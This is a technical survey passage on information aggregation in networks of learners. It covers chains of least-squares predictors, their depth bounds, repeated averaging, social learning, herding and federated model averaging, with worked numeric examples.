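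The network has no loops. Each learner sees some features of a case, such as a few of the measurements on a machine, and receives the predictions of one or more earlier learners, its parents. It fits the best linear predictor by choosing a weight for each feature and each incoming prediction to minimise the mean squared error. It then passes on only its prediction. The features may be correlated in any way, and several learners may see the same feature.

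The benchmark is again the best linear predictor from all the features, and a learner's excess error is its mean squared error minus that predictor's. If all the quantities are jointly normal with mean zero, as in the examples below, this predictor is also the mean of the pooled posterior.

### Features that are useless alone

The last learner in a chain may not match the yardstick, even if every feature appears somewhere along the way. An example from Kearns and colleagues, adapted here to a pressure gauge, shows why. Let y be the pressure inside a sealed tank and x₁ the air pressure outside, both measured as deviations from their averages. The two are independent, and each has variance 1. A gauge shows the difference, x₂ = y − x₁, so adding x₁ and x₂ gives y exactly.

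Suppose the learner with the barometer comes first. Air pressure alone contains no information about the tank, so this learner always predicts 0. That 0 tells the learner with the gauge nothing new, so its best prediction is half of x₂, with a mean squared error of 1/2. In the opposite order, the gauge learner passes on half of x₂, and the barometer learner doubles it, adds x₁ and is always right.

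Showing x₁ again at the end of the chain also solves the problem. For any two features, a chain of three learners that see x₁, x₂ and x₁ matches the central predictor, as Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*. With three features, repetition may not be enough. In their example, U, V and Z are independent standard normal quantities, ρ is a small number, and

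x₁ = Z + ρU,

x₂ = Z + ρV,

x₃ = Z − ρ(U + V),

Y = ρU = (2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)/3.

All three features consist mostly of the same disturbance Z, and a central learner cancels it by weighting them 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. With ρ = 0.1 and a chain whose learners see x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn, the learner with x₁ can remove only 1% of the error, because Z is much larger than the signal. The learner with x₂ cuts the error to about half its starting value by predicting roughly (x₁ − x₂)/2, in which Z almost cancels.

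The learner with x₃ can use its feature only by offsetting it against something that contains Z, and the prediction it receives contains hardly any Z. It therefore gives x₃ a weight of about −0.015 instead of −1/3, and the error only falls to 48%. If the chain keeps repeating the three features in this order, the error takes roughly 150 more learners to fall below 1% of its starting value, and it never reaches zero.

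### Why long chains work

Progress along a chain may be slow, but Kearns and colleagues prove that it continues as long as every feature keeps appearing along the chain. A learner can always copy its parent's prediction, so the error never rises. Least squares leaves a learner's errors uncorrelated with each of its inputs, including the parent's prediction. As with Aaronson's two Bayesians, the mean squared error therefore falls from parent to learner by exactly the mean squared difference between their predictions. So if the error barely falls from one learner to the next, their predictions barely differ.

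Now suppose that any M consecutive learners together see all the features. A chain of D learners contains about D/M separate blocks of this length. The total fall in error cannot exceed the starting error, so in at least one block the error falls by no more than about M/D of the starting error. The predictions are nearly the same throughout this block. Each learner's errors are uncorrelated with its own features, so the errors of the block's last learner are nearly uncorrelated with all the features. A linear predictor whose errors are uncorrelated with every feature is the best one, so this learner must be close to the best linear predictor that uses all the features.

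This gives an excess error of at most order M/√D if the features' mean squares and the sum of the absolute weights in the central predictor stay within fixed limits. Halving this bound takes a chain four times as long.

### How much depth is necessary

Kearns and colleagues extend the pressure example to d features to show that some problems require depth, the number of learners on the longest path to the one that gives the final prediction. Let z₁, …, z_d be independent standard normal variables, with x₁ = z₁, xᵢ = zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁ for the other features, and y = z_d. The features add up to y, so the central error is zero. But only the last feature, x_d, helps predict y by itself. The feature before it becomes useful only to a learner whose parent has already used x_d, and so on back to x₁.

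Each step can therefore bring in at most one new feature. If every learner observes a single feature and the depth D is smaller than d, every learner's error is at least 1/(D + 1), however many learners there are. For example, a hub that receives predictions directly from a thousand learners, each with one feature, forms a network of depth 2. The hub's error is at least 1/3, even if the thousand learners together observe all the features.

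*Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) closed the wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. It lowered the upper bound to order M²/D by applying the block argument repeatedly. The learner halfway along the chain already has a small excess error, so the error can fall only a little further in the second half. The second half must therefore contain a block in which the predictions change even less than the original argument guarantees.

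They also constructed problems in which the excess error stays above a fixed constant until D exceeds M², and is of order M²/D after that. If M is 10, the error may stay above that constant for the first 100 learners, and after that a chain has to be twice as long to halve the guaranteed error. These results describe the error's scaling much more precisely than its size. For problems of the kind used in the lower bound, the proven maximum and minimum error differ by a factor of about ten million.

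The slow problems also have to change with the length of the chain, because for any one problem the excess error eventually falls by at least a constant factor every M learners. In the three-feature example with ρ = 0.1, it eventually falls by about 6% every three learners. A smaller ρ makes the decline slower, so for any given length, the chain is too short if ρ is small enough.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation* (Pal, 2026) proves a lower bound of order 1/√D. This seems to contradict an upper bound of order M²/D, since 1/√D shrinks more slowly. The paper studies a chain in which the learners see x₁ to x_d from the example above in that order, repeatedly. This order is bad because each pass through the features brings only one new feature into use. After p passes, the error is at least 1/(36√p).

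But Pal holds the number of features fixed and covers only the first d − 1 passes, which is fewer than d² learners. Here M equals d, so M²/D is still above 1 and the upper bound rules nothing out. With ten features, Pal's result stops after 90 learners, where the error is at least 0.009. Extending the result to a longer chain requires more features, which also raises M. Kearns and colleagues had simulated this chain earlier and found that a curve of the form 1/√D fitted the errors better than 1/D.

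### One parent or two

*Optimal Networks* also studies what a designer can achieve by choosing the network and which single feature each learner sees. If each learner has only one parent, no finite depth guarantees an exact match for three or more features, even if the designer knows the distribution of the data. The proof uses the three-feature example with ρ² = 1/(40D). Once a chain has combined two of the features, each further learner can remove at most a fraction 10ρ² of the remaining error. After D learners, in whatever order they see the features, at least an eighth of the initial error is left.

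The designer can still keep the error small by always giving the next learner the feature most correlated with the remaining error. If each feature's mean square is at most 1 and the absolute values of the central predictor's weights sum to at most 1, this method keeps the excess error to at most 1/(D + 1).

A second parent removes the obstacle in the three-feature example. Suppose the learner with x₃ receives the predictions of both earlier learners. One is a multiple of x₁, which contains the disturbance Z, and the other is a mixture of x₁ and x₂. The third learner can combine these predictions to change the proportions of x₁ and x₂, then use x₃ to form (2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)/3 exactly. No chain can do this, because a learner with one parent receives a single mixture of the earlier features and can only rescale it as a whole.

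To make this work for every problem, the designer needs a network that does not depend on knowing which feature will help next. Bateni and colleagues first construct one with three parents per learner. It works in rounds:

1. The current best prediction goes to a group of learners that each see a different feature. Unless this prediction already matches the central one, its errors are correlated with some feature, so at least one learner improves on it.
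2. A tree of further learners merges the results into one prediction that is at least as good as the best of them.
3. Another group of learners combines the merged prediction with those of earlier rounds, so that later rounds keep everything found so far.

Every round adds a new combination of features, so d − 1 rounds are enough. Each round needs on the order of d learners and a depth on the order of log d, so the whole network has on the order of d² learners and a depth on the order of d log d.

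For two parents, they replace each three-parent learner with a fixed group of two-parent learners that produces the same prediction. They worked out this group with the help of the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Its size does not depend on d, but it is enormous because it contains every two-parent network of up to 303 learners, all running in parallel. This proves that two parents are enough, but the resulting network is too large to build. The three-parent version needs at most 4d² learners, or 400 for ten features.

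For three or more features, the results are:

| Parents per learner | Designer knows the distribution | Network fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| One | Excess error of order 1/D | Excess error between order 1/D and order d²/D |
| Two | Exact at a depth of order d | Exact at a depth of order d log d |
| Three | Exact at depth d | Exact at a depth of order d log d |

The depths needed for an exact match can be reduced by at most a constant factor. The number of learners must also grow with d², because the central predictor's weights depend on the correlation between every pair of features, and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs. In the counting argument, a learner with two parents accounts for at most three pairs, so some problems with ten features need at least 15 learners, and some with a hundred need at least 1,650.

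### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, a linear prediction can fall below 0 or above 1, so learners usually fit a logistic model instead. It adds up the weighted inputs to get log-odds and converts them into a probability. In *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026), learners pass on the log-odds. A learner can then repeat its parent's prediction by giving those log-odds a weight of 1, so the log loss never rises along a chain. A logistic model generally cannot repeat a prediction that it receives as a probability.

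The rest of the argument carries over with a different measure of progress. The fall in log loss from one learner to the next equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, which is at least twice the mean squared difference between their probabilities. So a small fall in loss again means the predictions are close. The argument gave an upper bound of order M/√D, which *Optimal Rates* later lowered to M²/D, as for linear predictors.

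The lower bounds carry over too. Suppose the features are normally distributed and the true log-odds are a linear combination of them. Then each learner's log-odds are its least-squares prediction of the true log-odds, scaled down, so the examples that are slow with least squares are also slow here. Pal's bound also holds for log loss and a range of other convex losses.

### Real data and the model's assumptions

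Kearns and colleagues tested chains of 50 learners on two public datasets. One task was to predict wine quality from 11 measurements, and the other was to predict the energy use of household appliances from 26. Each learner saw a random selection of between 10% and 50% of the features. For the wines, the error on new data quickly approached that of a central linear model at every selection size. The same happened for the appliances, except that learners with 10% of the features had not reached that level by the end of the chain. In these tests the chains did far better than the worst-case bounds guarantee.

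Besides depth, the number of learners whose predictions fed into a given learner affected accuracy. When predictions flowed from the branches of a tree to its root, the error fell steadily as this number grew.

The learners can use richer models than linear ones. Kearns and colleagues let each learner search its own class of functions, such as decision trees, for ones that correlate with its remaining errors, and then fit linear weights to them. A similar upper bound holds, but it now compares the learners with the best sum of functions that each use one learner's features. Such a sum leaves out patterns that depend on how different learners' features interact, as in the parity problem. In the experiments, chains of small neural networks were ultimately more accurate than the central linear model, although the error sometimes rose from one learner to the next.

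Most of the proofs also assume that every learner fits its weights to the true distribution, although Kearns and colleagues show that their upper bounds still hold with enough data. Small errors can have large effects in the exact constructions. In the three-feature example with two parents, the last learner has to multiply the prediction based on x₁ by about 33, which magnifies any rounding error in that prediction by the same factor.

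Imperfect fitting can also help. In the pressure example, a barometer learner with a limited sample would find a small correlation by chance and pass on, say, 0.01x₁ instead of 0. The gauge learner could multiply this by 100 and recover the air pressure exactly.

Finally, each learner must pass on its actual prediction. If one learner in a chain passed on a constant instead, the chain would lose everything it had gathered up to that point, and the learners after it would have to start again from their own features.

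## Averaging neighbours' beliefs and watching their decisions

The learners in the previous section fit their weights to data. Many groups use cruder methods, in which each member takes a fixed weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs or sees only their decisions. If evidence keeps arriving, such groups usually still reach the truth, but before then they can do far worse than a central learner and waste nearly all of the evidence.

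### Repeated averaging

Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest rule in 1974. Learner i starts with an estimate xᵢ(0) and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates and its own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where learner i's weights wᵢⱼ sum to one. If messages can travel from any learner to any other, and everyone gives their own estimate some weight, all the estimates converge to the same number, Σᵢ vᵢ xᵢ(0). The vᵢ are the learners' centralities. They sum to one and satisfy vⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢⱼ, so a learner is central if other central learners give it a lot of weight. This equation also means that the average weighted by centrality stays the same from round to round. The estimates draw together while that average stands still, so they must meet there.

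The weights in the limit therefore depend on who listens to whom, not on who has good evidence. Mossel and Tamuz give the formula for learners who have two-way links and take an equal average of the estimates they hear, including their own. Each learner's weight in the limit is proportional to the number of estimates it hears. Suppose ten learners each have a thermometer with error variance 1, and nine of them are linked only to the tenth, the hub. The hub hears ten estimates and the others hear two each, so the hub's reading gets a weight of 10/28 and every other reading gets 2/28. The final estimate has a variance of 0.17. A single learner with all ten readings would weight them equally, because they are equally precise, and get a variance of 0.10. The group's weights would be right only if the hub's thermometer had one-fifth the error variance of the others.

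Adding members doesn't solve this problem. In a star of a thousand learners, the hub's reading still has a weight of one third, and the variance is 0.11 instead of 0.001. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson proved in 2010 that a large group reaches the truth by averaging if and only if the centrality of its most central member shrinks to zero as the group grows. For independent estimates with the same variance σ², this holds because the final variance, σ² Σ vᵢ², lies between σ² times the square of the largest centrality and σ² times the largest centrality, so it shrinks to zero exactly when that centrality does. The condition concerns only the limit, so a group can satisfy it and still give its best thermometers too little weight.

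If the designer can choose the weights, averaging can match the central estimate. *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, 2015) uses the Metropolis scheme, in which neighbours i and j give each other the weight 1/max(dᵢ + 1, dⱼ + 1), where dᵢ is the number of i's neighbours, and each learner gives itself the remaining weight. Each of the n learners then has centrality 1/n. If the learners average their precisions and, separately, their readings multiplied by precision, the ratio of the two averages converges to the precision-weighted mean. To include a prior in the right proportion, they also need to know n.

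All this fails if one member never updates. Mossel and Tamuz call such a member a cheater and leave its effect as an exercise. Suppose ten learners weight one another equally and one of them always repeats the number s. After the first round the other nine share a value x, and each further round moves them to (9x + s)/10, so their distance from s shrinks by a tenth. After 44 rounds, 1% of it is left. In a group of a hundred this takes about 460 rounds, but the group still converges to s, whatever the other 99 readings were. The same happens in any connected network, because the stubborn member's number reaches everyone and nobody else keeps repeating their original reading. If two stubborn members disagree, the others end up somewhere between them.

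### Averaging with fresh evidence

In non-Bayesian social learning, new evidence arrives every round. The learners apply Bayes' rule to their own data but average their neighbours' beliefs instead of working out what those beliefs imply. Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, study a log-linear version. Each learner updates on its new observation, sends the result to its neighbours, and takes a weighted geometric average of what it receives. If λᵢ is learner i's log-odds for the true hypothesis against a particular false one, and ℓⱼ is learner j's new evidence increment, then

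λᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (λⱼ(t) + ℓⱼ(t + 1)).

Multiplying by the centralities and adding up over the learners shows that the central-weighted average of the log-odds grows by Σⱼ vⱼ ℓⱼ in each round. The expected value of ℓⱼ is Dⱼ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between learner j's data under the true hypothesis and under the false one. Averaging keeps the learners close to one another, so in the long run everyone's log-odds grow at the rate

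Σⱼ vⱼ Dⱼ per round.

A central learner adds all the increments, so its log-odds grow at the rate Σⱼ Dⱼ. With equal centralities, the averaging learners' log-odds grow at 1/n of that rate.

For the three sensors on a faulty machine, each reading adds 0.34 on average to the log-odds of a fault. A central learner needs about 6 rounds to get from the prior of 20% to 99%. The averaging learners need about 18, as would a learner that talked to nobody. Averaging makes the learners' beliefs steadier here, but on average no more confident.

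The learners do gain when they know different things. In an example from Lalitha and colleagues, the four hypotheses form a two-by-two grid. One learner's data reveal only the column and the other's only the row, so they can find the truth together but not alone. With the weights in the example, the first learner has a centrality of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The pair therefore rejects the wrong row at a fifth of the speed of a central learner, however good the second learner's data are.

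Nedić and colleagues prove similar results for networks whose links change over time. They also cover the case where no hypothesis is true, in which the group settles on the one that best fits everyone's combined data. Their guarantee takes effect only after a delay that can be of order n² log n rounds. A variant in which learners also use the previous round's messages reduces the delay to order n log n, but it requires a fixed network and a rough estimate of n.

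### When rescaling the evidence helps

To restore the missing factor of n, every learner can multiply its increments by n before averaging, or by 1/vⱼ when centralities differ. The centrality-weighted average of the log-odds then grows by exactly Σⱼ ℓⱼ. When everyone hears everyone with equal weight, this gives the pooled posterior in every round. After two alarms and one quiet reading, for example, the three factory learners move to log-odds of 1.16, 1.16 and −3.93. Their average is −0.54, a probability of 37%, which matches the pooled posterior.

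Rescaling requires conditionally independent readings and correct centralities. If the three displays all repeat one sensor, rescaling counts its reading three times. In a sparse network, rescaling is also only approximately right at any given moment, because it multiplies a learner's own latest reading by n before that reading has spread. In a group of a hundred, one false alarm can briefly convince the learner that received it.

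Without rescaling, the learners are much better at choosing the more likely hypothesis than at estimating its probability. With equal centralities and an even prior, their log-odds are roughly the central learner's divided by n, so they usually have the same sign. The group therefore loses little if it only has to choose a hypothesis, but its underconfidence worsens its score under squared error or log loss. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the chance of a wrong choice falls at the same exponential rate as a central learner's when the data are independent across learners.

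Two error probabilities can fall at the same rate while one stays much larger, as with e⁻ᵗ and 100e⁻ᵗ. Carpentiero and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind remains forever, even under the best possible rule for combining messages, because the latest readings from distant learners are still on their way. Suppose ten learners stand in a line and receive normally distributed readings that are as informative on average as the factory sensors. The learner at the end is always 36 readings behind a central learner that has all the data. Each missing reading raises the chance of error by about 9%, so the end learner errs about 21 times as often as the central one, however long the group continues. A learner near the middle of the line is 16 readings behind and errs about 4 times as often. The penalty doesn't last when the learners are estimating a temperature, because 36 missing readings out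 of 10,000 raise the variance by only 0.4%.

### Which average, and who is in it

An earlier and influential rule, by Ali Jadbabaie and colleagues (2012), averages probabilities instead of their logarithms. Everyone still learns the truth, but Lalitha and colleagues show that learning is strictly slower than when logarithms are averaged. An arithmetic average depends mostly on its largest terms. If one learner gives a false hypothesis a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a hundred, the arithmetic average is about one in two hundred, while the geometric average is one in ten thousand. *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of networks, the two rules are equally fast only if all the learners see the same data. It also describes an "inept agent" effect, in which one self-confident member with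 poor data slows everyone down considerably under arithmetic averaging. With geometric averaging, the others can reduce this effect by giving that member little weight.

Geometric averaging has its own weakness. Nedić and colleagues note that if any learner gives a hypothesis zero probability, everyone's probability for it eventually becomes zero, whatever the evidence.

New evidence reduces a stubborn member's influence on a group but may not eliminate it. Kayaalp and colleagues measure a member's influence by how far the group's final belief moves when that member's reports are fixed. If the server averages everyone's log-odds with equal weight, the group's log-odds settle around the stubborn member's log-odds plus one round of everyone else's evidence. Suppose nine learners watch sensors on a faulty machine, each gaining an average of 0.34 in log-odds per round, while a tenth always reports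 a 1% chance of a fault. The group's log-odds then hover around −4.60 + 9 × 0.34 ≈ −1.5, or 18%, although any of the nine would have become certain of the fault alone. With 99 honest members instead of nine, the same calculation gives near certainty.

An uninformed learner can have the same effect as a stubborn one. In another version of the grid example, the learner whose data reveal the column stops listening to the learner whose data reveal the row, so it stays at 50–50 on the row forever. The second learner gives this view half the weight in each round, so it never becomes sure of the row, as it would have from its own data alone.

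### Sending part of a belief

When there are many hypotheses, sending a whole belief every round takes a lot of communication. In *Distributed Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Rao and Vyavahare, 2024), learners instead send their probability for one randomly chosen hypothesis per round, and receivers fill in the other probabilities from earlier messages. For each hypothesis, a learner then takes the lowest probability among its neighbours' beliefs, its own previous belief and the belief its private data support, and rescales the results to sum to one.

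Everyone still learns the truth, and rejects each false hypothesis at least as fast as the learner best placed to reject it would alone. This guaranteed speed is better than an average over the learners but can be much lower than the central learner's sum. With three equally good sensors, the group is guaranteed only the speed of one. The random choice is essential, because if the learners always send their probability for the same hypothesis, the proof of learning no longer holds, and Rao and Vyavahare conclude that the group does not learn the truth.

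A group can also lose evidence when its members skip whole messages. In one of Kayaalp and colleagues' settings, members sometimes skip a report but still adopt the server's latest belief as their new prior. This overwrites whatever they had just observed, so a member who reports in half the rounds contributes half its evidence.

### Herds

Learners who see only decisions face a harder problem. In the standard herding model, which economists introduced in 1992, learners decide once each, in order, and each sees all the earlier decisions. Suppose inspectors examine a machine that is as likely as not to be faulty. Each has a separate sensor that is right 70% of the time, and an undecided inspector goes with the sensor. The machine is in fact sound, but the first two sensors give false alarms:

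| Inspector | Own sensor | Probability of a fault from earlier verdicts | With own reading | Verdict | Central learner with all readings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm | 50% | 70% | Faulty | 70% |
| 2 | Alarm | 70% | 84% | Faulty | 84% |
| 3 | Quiet | 84% | 70% | Faulty | 70% |
| 4 | Quiet | 84% | 70% | Faulty | 50% |
| 5 | Quiet | 84% | 70% | Faulty | 30% |

The third inspector would say "faulty" whatever the sensor showed, so the fourth inspector learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth and all later inspectors are therefore in the same position as the third. The inspectors all reason correctly, yet the group never uses more than the first two readings. If those had disagreed, they would have cancelled out and the next two inspectors would have started afresh. A herd therefore begins when such a pair agrees, and it is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 16%.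 A central learner's probability of error would keep falling as it received more readings.

Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that the outcome depends on how strong a single signal can be. If its strength is limited, as with these sensors, a wrong herd can last forever. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, someone will eventually receive one that outweighs any number of earlier verdicts, and the group learns the truth. Normally distributed readings can be arbitrarily strong, because an extreme enough reading can justify any degree of confidence.

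But the wait for a dissenter can be long. Suppose readings have variance 1 and a mean of +1 for faulty machines and −1 for sound ones, and the earlier verdicts imply a 99.9% probability of a fault. If the machine is sound, each inspector has only a 0.7% chance of getting a reading strong enough to justify dissent. More than a hundred inspectors may agree with the earlier verdicts before one dissents.

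### Groups that keep watching one another

Learners who decide repeatedly and receive a new private signal each time will eventually have enough evidence of their own to decide correctly, so the question is how fast they learn. If the chance of a wrong decision after t rounds is roughly e⁻ʳᵗ, then r is the speed of learning. A group of n learners who share their signals learns n times as fast as one learner.

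In *Rational Groupthink* (2014), Harel, Mossel and colleagues prove that when everyone sees everyone else's past decisions but not their signals, the speed of learning stays below a fixed limit, however large the group. With normally distributed signals, the limit is four times a lone learner's speed, so a group of any size that shares only decisions eventually makes more mistakes than four learners who share their signals. For sensors that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a limit of about 3.9 times a lone learner's speed.

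Harel and colleagues attribute the loss to early rounds in which everyone happens to make the same wrong decision. A learner needs strong private evidence to depart from a unanimous group, and each round without a dissenter makes the group's view seem slightly better supported. If the error persists for a long time, every member's own signals are likely to strongly favour the correct decision, even though all of them still make the wrong one.

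The result extends to learners who see only their neighbours and who may plan ahead, for example by choosing a worse action now to draw out information later. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, show this for any network in which information can travel between every pair of learners, provided there is a limit to how strong a signal can be. Their argument is by contradiction:

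1. All the learners learn at the same speed, because each can copy a neighbour.
2. If that speed were very high, past decisions would soon be stronger evidence than any private record of signals could be.
3. Everyone would then ignore their own signals, so new decisions would reveal nothing new.
4. The evidence from decisions would stop growing, which contradicts the high speed.

The speed is therefore at most twice the largest log-likelihood ratio of any signal. When signals are right 90% of the time, this limit is less than ten times the speed of a lone learner, so a group of a thousand loses at least 99% of its information.

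These are limits on long-run speed, but similar losses can appear early. Harel and colleagues consider larger and larger groups, with each member's signals weakening so that the group's total evidence per round stays the same. In a large group, everyone almost certainly follows the first round's majority for any fixed number of rounds afterwards. In their example, that majority is right at most 84% of the time, while a central learner would be right 98% of the time after four rounds.

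Learners who exchange beliefs and combine them by crude averaging can match the central learner's exponential rate, while fully rational learners who see only decisions cannot come close in a large group. Harel and colleagues attribute a similar contrast to the different assumptions about rationality, but the messages also differ, since one group shares beliefs and the other only decisions.

People show some of the same pattern. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 participants guessed over 20 rounds whether an urn was mostly red or mostly green. Each round, they got a new private signal that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw others' guesses did better than those who worked alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When participants also saw everyone's signals, the larger groups were more accurate. Simulated Bayesian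 learners in groups of eight are right 90% of the time in the last round if they see only each other's guesses, and more than 99% if they share signals.

Contrary to the theory, participants who already saw every signal did better when they also saw the others' guesses, even though the guesses could not contain any further information. When the signals were nearly balanced, participants who saw both picked the colour with more signals 79% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw only the signals. Many participants added up the signals badly, so having all the data did not make them central learners, and seeing the others' guesses helped correct their mistakes.

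## Combining separately fitted models

A learner can also fit a model to its own data and send the model's parameters (the numbers that fitting adjusts, such as the slope of a line or the weights of a neural network) instead of the data. Whether the combined model matches one fitted to all the data depends on what else the learners send, how often they exchange parameters, and how similar their data are.

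### Estimates and the information behind them

Suppose two learners estimate how many degrees a bearing warms per unit of load. They assume that the rise is proportional to the load, with independent errors of variance 1. The first learner measures a rise of 3 degrees at a load of 1, so it estimates a slope of 3. The second also measures 3 degrees, but at a load of 3, so it estimates a slope of 1.

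Least squares chooses the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors. A learner's information about the slope is the sum of its squared loads, which is 1 for the first learner and 9 for the second. Weighting the estimates by this information gives

(1 × 3 + 9 × 1) / (1 + 9) = 1.2,

which is also the slope that a central learner would fit to both readings. The plain average is 2, further from 1.2 than the second learner's own estimate. Weighting by the number of readings doesn't help, because each learner has one.

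The estimates alone cannot determine the pooled slope. If the estimate of 3 had information 9 and the estimate of 1 had information 1, the pooled slope would be 2.8. Learners that send both their estimates and the information get the exact pooled slope, as the thermometers that sent their precisions did.

With several slopes, each learner's information is a matrix Hⱼ, which also records how its inputs vary together. If θⱼ is the list of slopes that learner j estimates, the pooled fit is

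(H₁ + … + Hₘ)⁻¹ (H₁θ₁ + … + Hₘθₘ).

This formula is the solution in *FedSplit* (Pathak and Wainwright, 2020), written in terms of the local estimates. A model with a thousand slopes has an information matrix with about 500,000 distinct entries. For a neural network with 7 billion weights, the matrix has over 10¹⁹, far too many to send. A neural network's matrix also describes its errors only near the fitted weights, so the formula would not be exact.

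### Averaging gradients, and drift

Gradient descent does not need the matrices. It starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, the direction that reduces the error fastest. The gradient for all the data is the average of the learners' gradients, weighted by sample size. Learners that start from the same parameters and average their gradients this way at every step therefore follow exactly the same path as a central learner. This works for any model with gradients, including neural networks, but the learners must exchange gradients at every step.

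Federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs fewer exchanges than averaging gradients at every step. A server sends out the current model, each learner takes several gradient steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models. If each learner takes only one step, this is the same as averaging gradients, but with more steps it generally is not.

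Suppose the two bearing learners start from the correct slope of 1.2 and use a step size of 0.1. The first local step raises one learner's slope by 0.18 and lowers the other's by 0.18, so the average is still 1.2. The second step raises the first learner's slope by another 0.16 but lowers the second's by only 0.02, because the second learner has almost reached its own estimate. The average therefore rises to 1.27. The learners drift towards the optima for their own data at different speeds, so their movements no longer cancel.

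After K local steps, a learner with information hⱼ has only (1 − 0.1hⱼ)ᴷ of its original distance to its own estimate left. The average therefore settles where the estimates have weights of 1 − (1 − 0.1hⱼ)ᴷ, when the correct weights are proportional to hⱼ:

| Local steps between exchanges | Weight on the estimate of 3 | Weight on the estimate of 1 | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
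| 2 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A smaller step size reduces the error but slows progress. According to *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021), the shift for quadratic errors is at most on the order of the step size times K − 1. With a step size of 0.01, ten local steps lead to a slope of 1.27. However, *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) gives a regression problem in which taking several local steps with a constant step size, even a small one, misses the optimum.

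Drift does no harm if every learner's data have the same optimum, but Pathak and Wainwright point out that there would then be little reason to combine the data. In the bearing example, the two estimates may differ only because of noise, and more readings would then bring them together. But if the true relation is curved, a learner that tests light loads and one that tests heavy loads will fit different slopes however many readings they take.

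Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculates how much accuracy learners must give up for speed when their errors are quadratic. Let μ and L be the smallest and largest curvatures of the learners' errors, which are 1 and 9 in the example. Let ζ be the root-mean-square size of their gradients at the pooled answer, here 1.8, which measures how strongly their data disagree. With a suitable server step, each round leaves at most a fraction (χ − 1)/(χ + 1) of the distance to the final value, where χ lies between 1 and L/μ. Wang proves that the smallest achievable worst-case error is

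ζ(L − μχ) / (2μL√χ)

for methods that apply one fixed local rule to every learner and remember nothing between rounds.

In the bearing example, learners can avoid any error if they settle for a guarantee of removing a fifth of the remaining distance per round. If they want a guarantee of halving it, the error can be as large as 0.35, and if they want to finish in one round, it can reach 0.8. The plain average, which is 2, is exactly 0.8 from the correct slope, so the example is already a worst case. Local gradient descent with small enough steps achieves Wang's limit, so no other rule of this kind has a better guarantee. FedSplit avoids this limitation by changing the update so that the process can settle only at the pooled answer.

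### Averaging once

Learners whose data come from the same distribution can do well with a single exchange. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, divide N readings at random among m machines. Each machine fits the model to its own N/m readings, and the server takes a plain average of the parameters. They prove that the mean squared error is at most

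2σ²/N + Cσ²m²/N² + smaller terms,

where σ²/N is the central learner's approximate error when N is large, and C depends on the problem. The factor of 2 can be replaced by any number above 1.

The second term comes largely from bias. Averaging cancels the machines' random errors but not a tendency to err in the same direction. For example, suppose each machine estimates a failure rate as one divided by the mean of ten waiting times between failures. If the waiting times are exponentially distributed, each estimate is 11% too high on average, and averaging over more machines does not reduce this bias. A central learner's estimate from 10,000 waiting times is only 0.01% too high on average.

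The error falls at the central learner's rate as long as the number of machines is at most of order √N. Ignoring constants, a million readings could go to a thousand machines with a thousand readings each. Zhang and colleagues raise the limit to order N^(2/3) by having each machine fit the model again to a random fraction r of its readings. If θ₁ is the first estimate and θ₂ the second, the machine sends

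(θ₁ − rθ₂) / (1 − r),

which cancels most of the bias. In the failure-rate example with r = 1/2, the average error falls from 11% too high to about 3% too low.

The theorem also requires the curvature of the error to change smoothly. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the curvature jumps at the optimum. The bias of each machine's estimate then shrinks so slowly that averaging the estimates is no better than using one machine's estimate, up to a constant factor.

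### Bayesian versions

Learners can also send distributions over the parameters. If their data are conditionally independent given the parameters, the pooled posterior is again the prior times one likelihood factor per learner, but for most models these factors have no simple form. *Partitioned Variational Inference* (2018) replaces each with an approximate factor tⱼ from a manageable family, such as normal curves, so the shared belief is

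q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × t₁(θ) × … × tₘ(θ).

All the factors start at 1, so the initial belief is the prior. A learner then updates its factor in three steps:

1. It divides its own old factor out of the shared belief, so it won't count its data twice.
2. It combines the result with its actual data and finds the closest distribution in the family.
3. It works out the new factor that this distribution implies, and sends the server the change.

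The method is exact if the true factors belong to the family. In the bearing example with a normal prior, normal factors represent the two estimates and their information, so the result is the pooled posterior. If the true factors don't belong to the family, the choice of family causes an error. For example, if a learner sees three alarms in three trials, its likelihood for the alarm rate θ is θ³, which increases until θ = 1 and is not shaped like a normal curve.

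Volker Tresp's Bayesian committee machine, from 2000, combines predictions instead of parameters. It is often used with Gaussian processes, which put a prior on a whole unknown curve. Each of M learners predicts the curve's value at a new point, with mean μⱼ and variance vⱼ. If the prior at that point has mean 0 and variance v₀, the combined prediction has

1/v = 1/v₁ + … + 1/v_M − (M − 1)/v₀,

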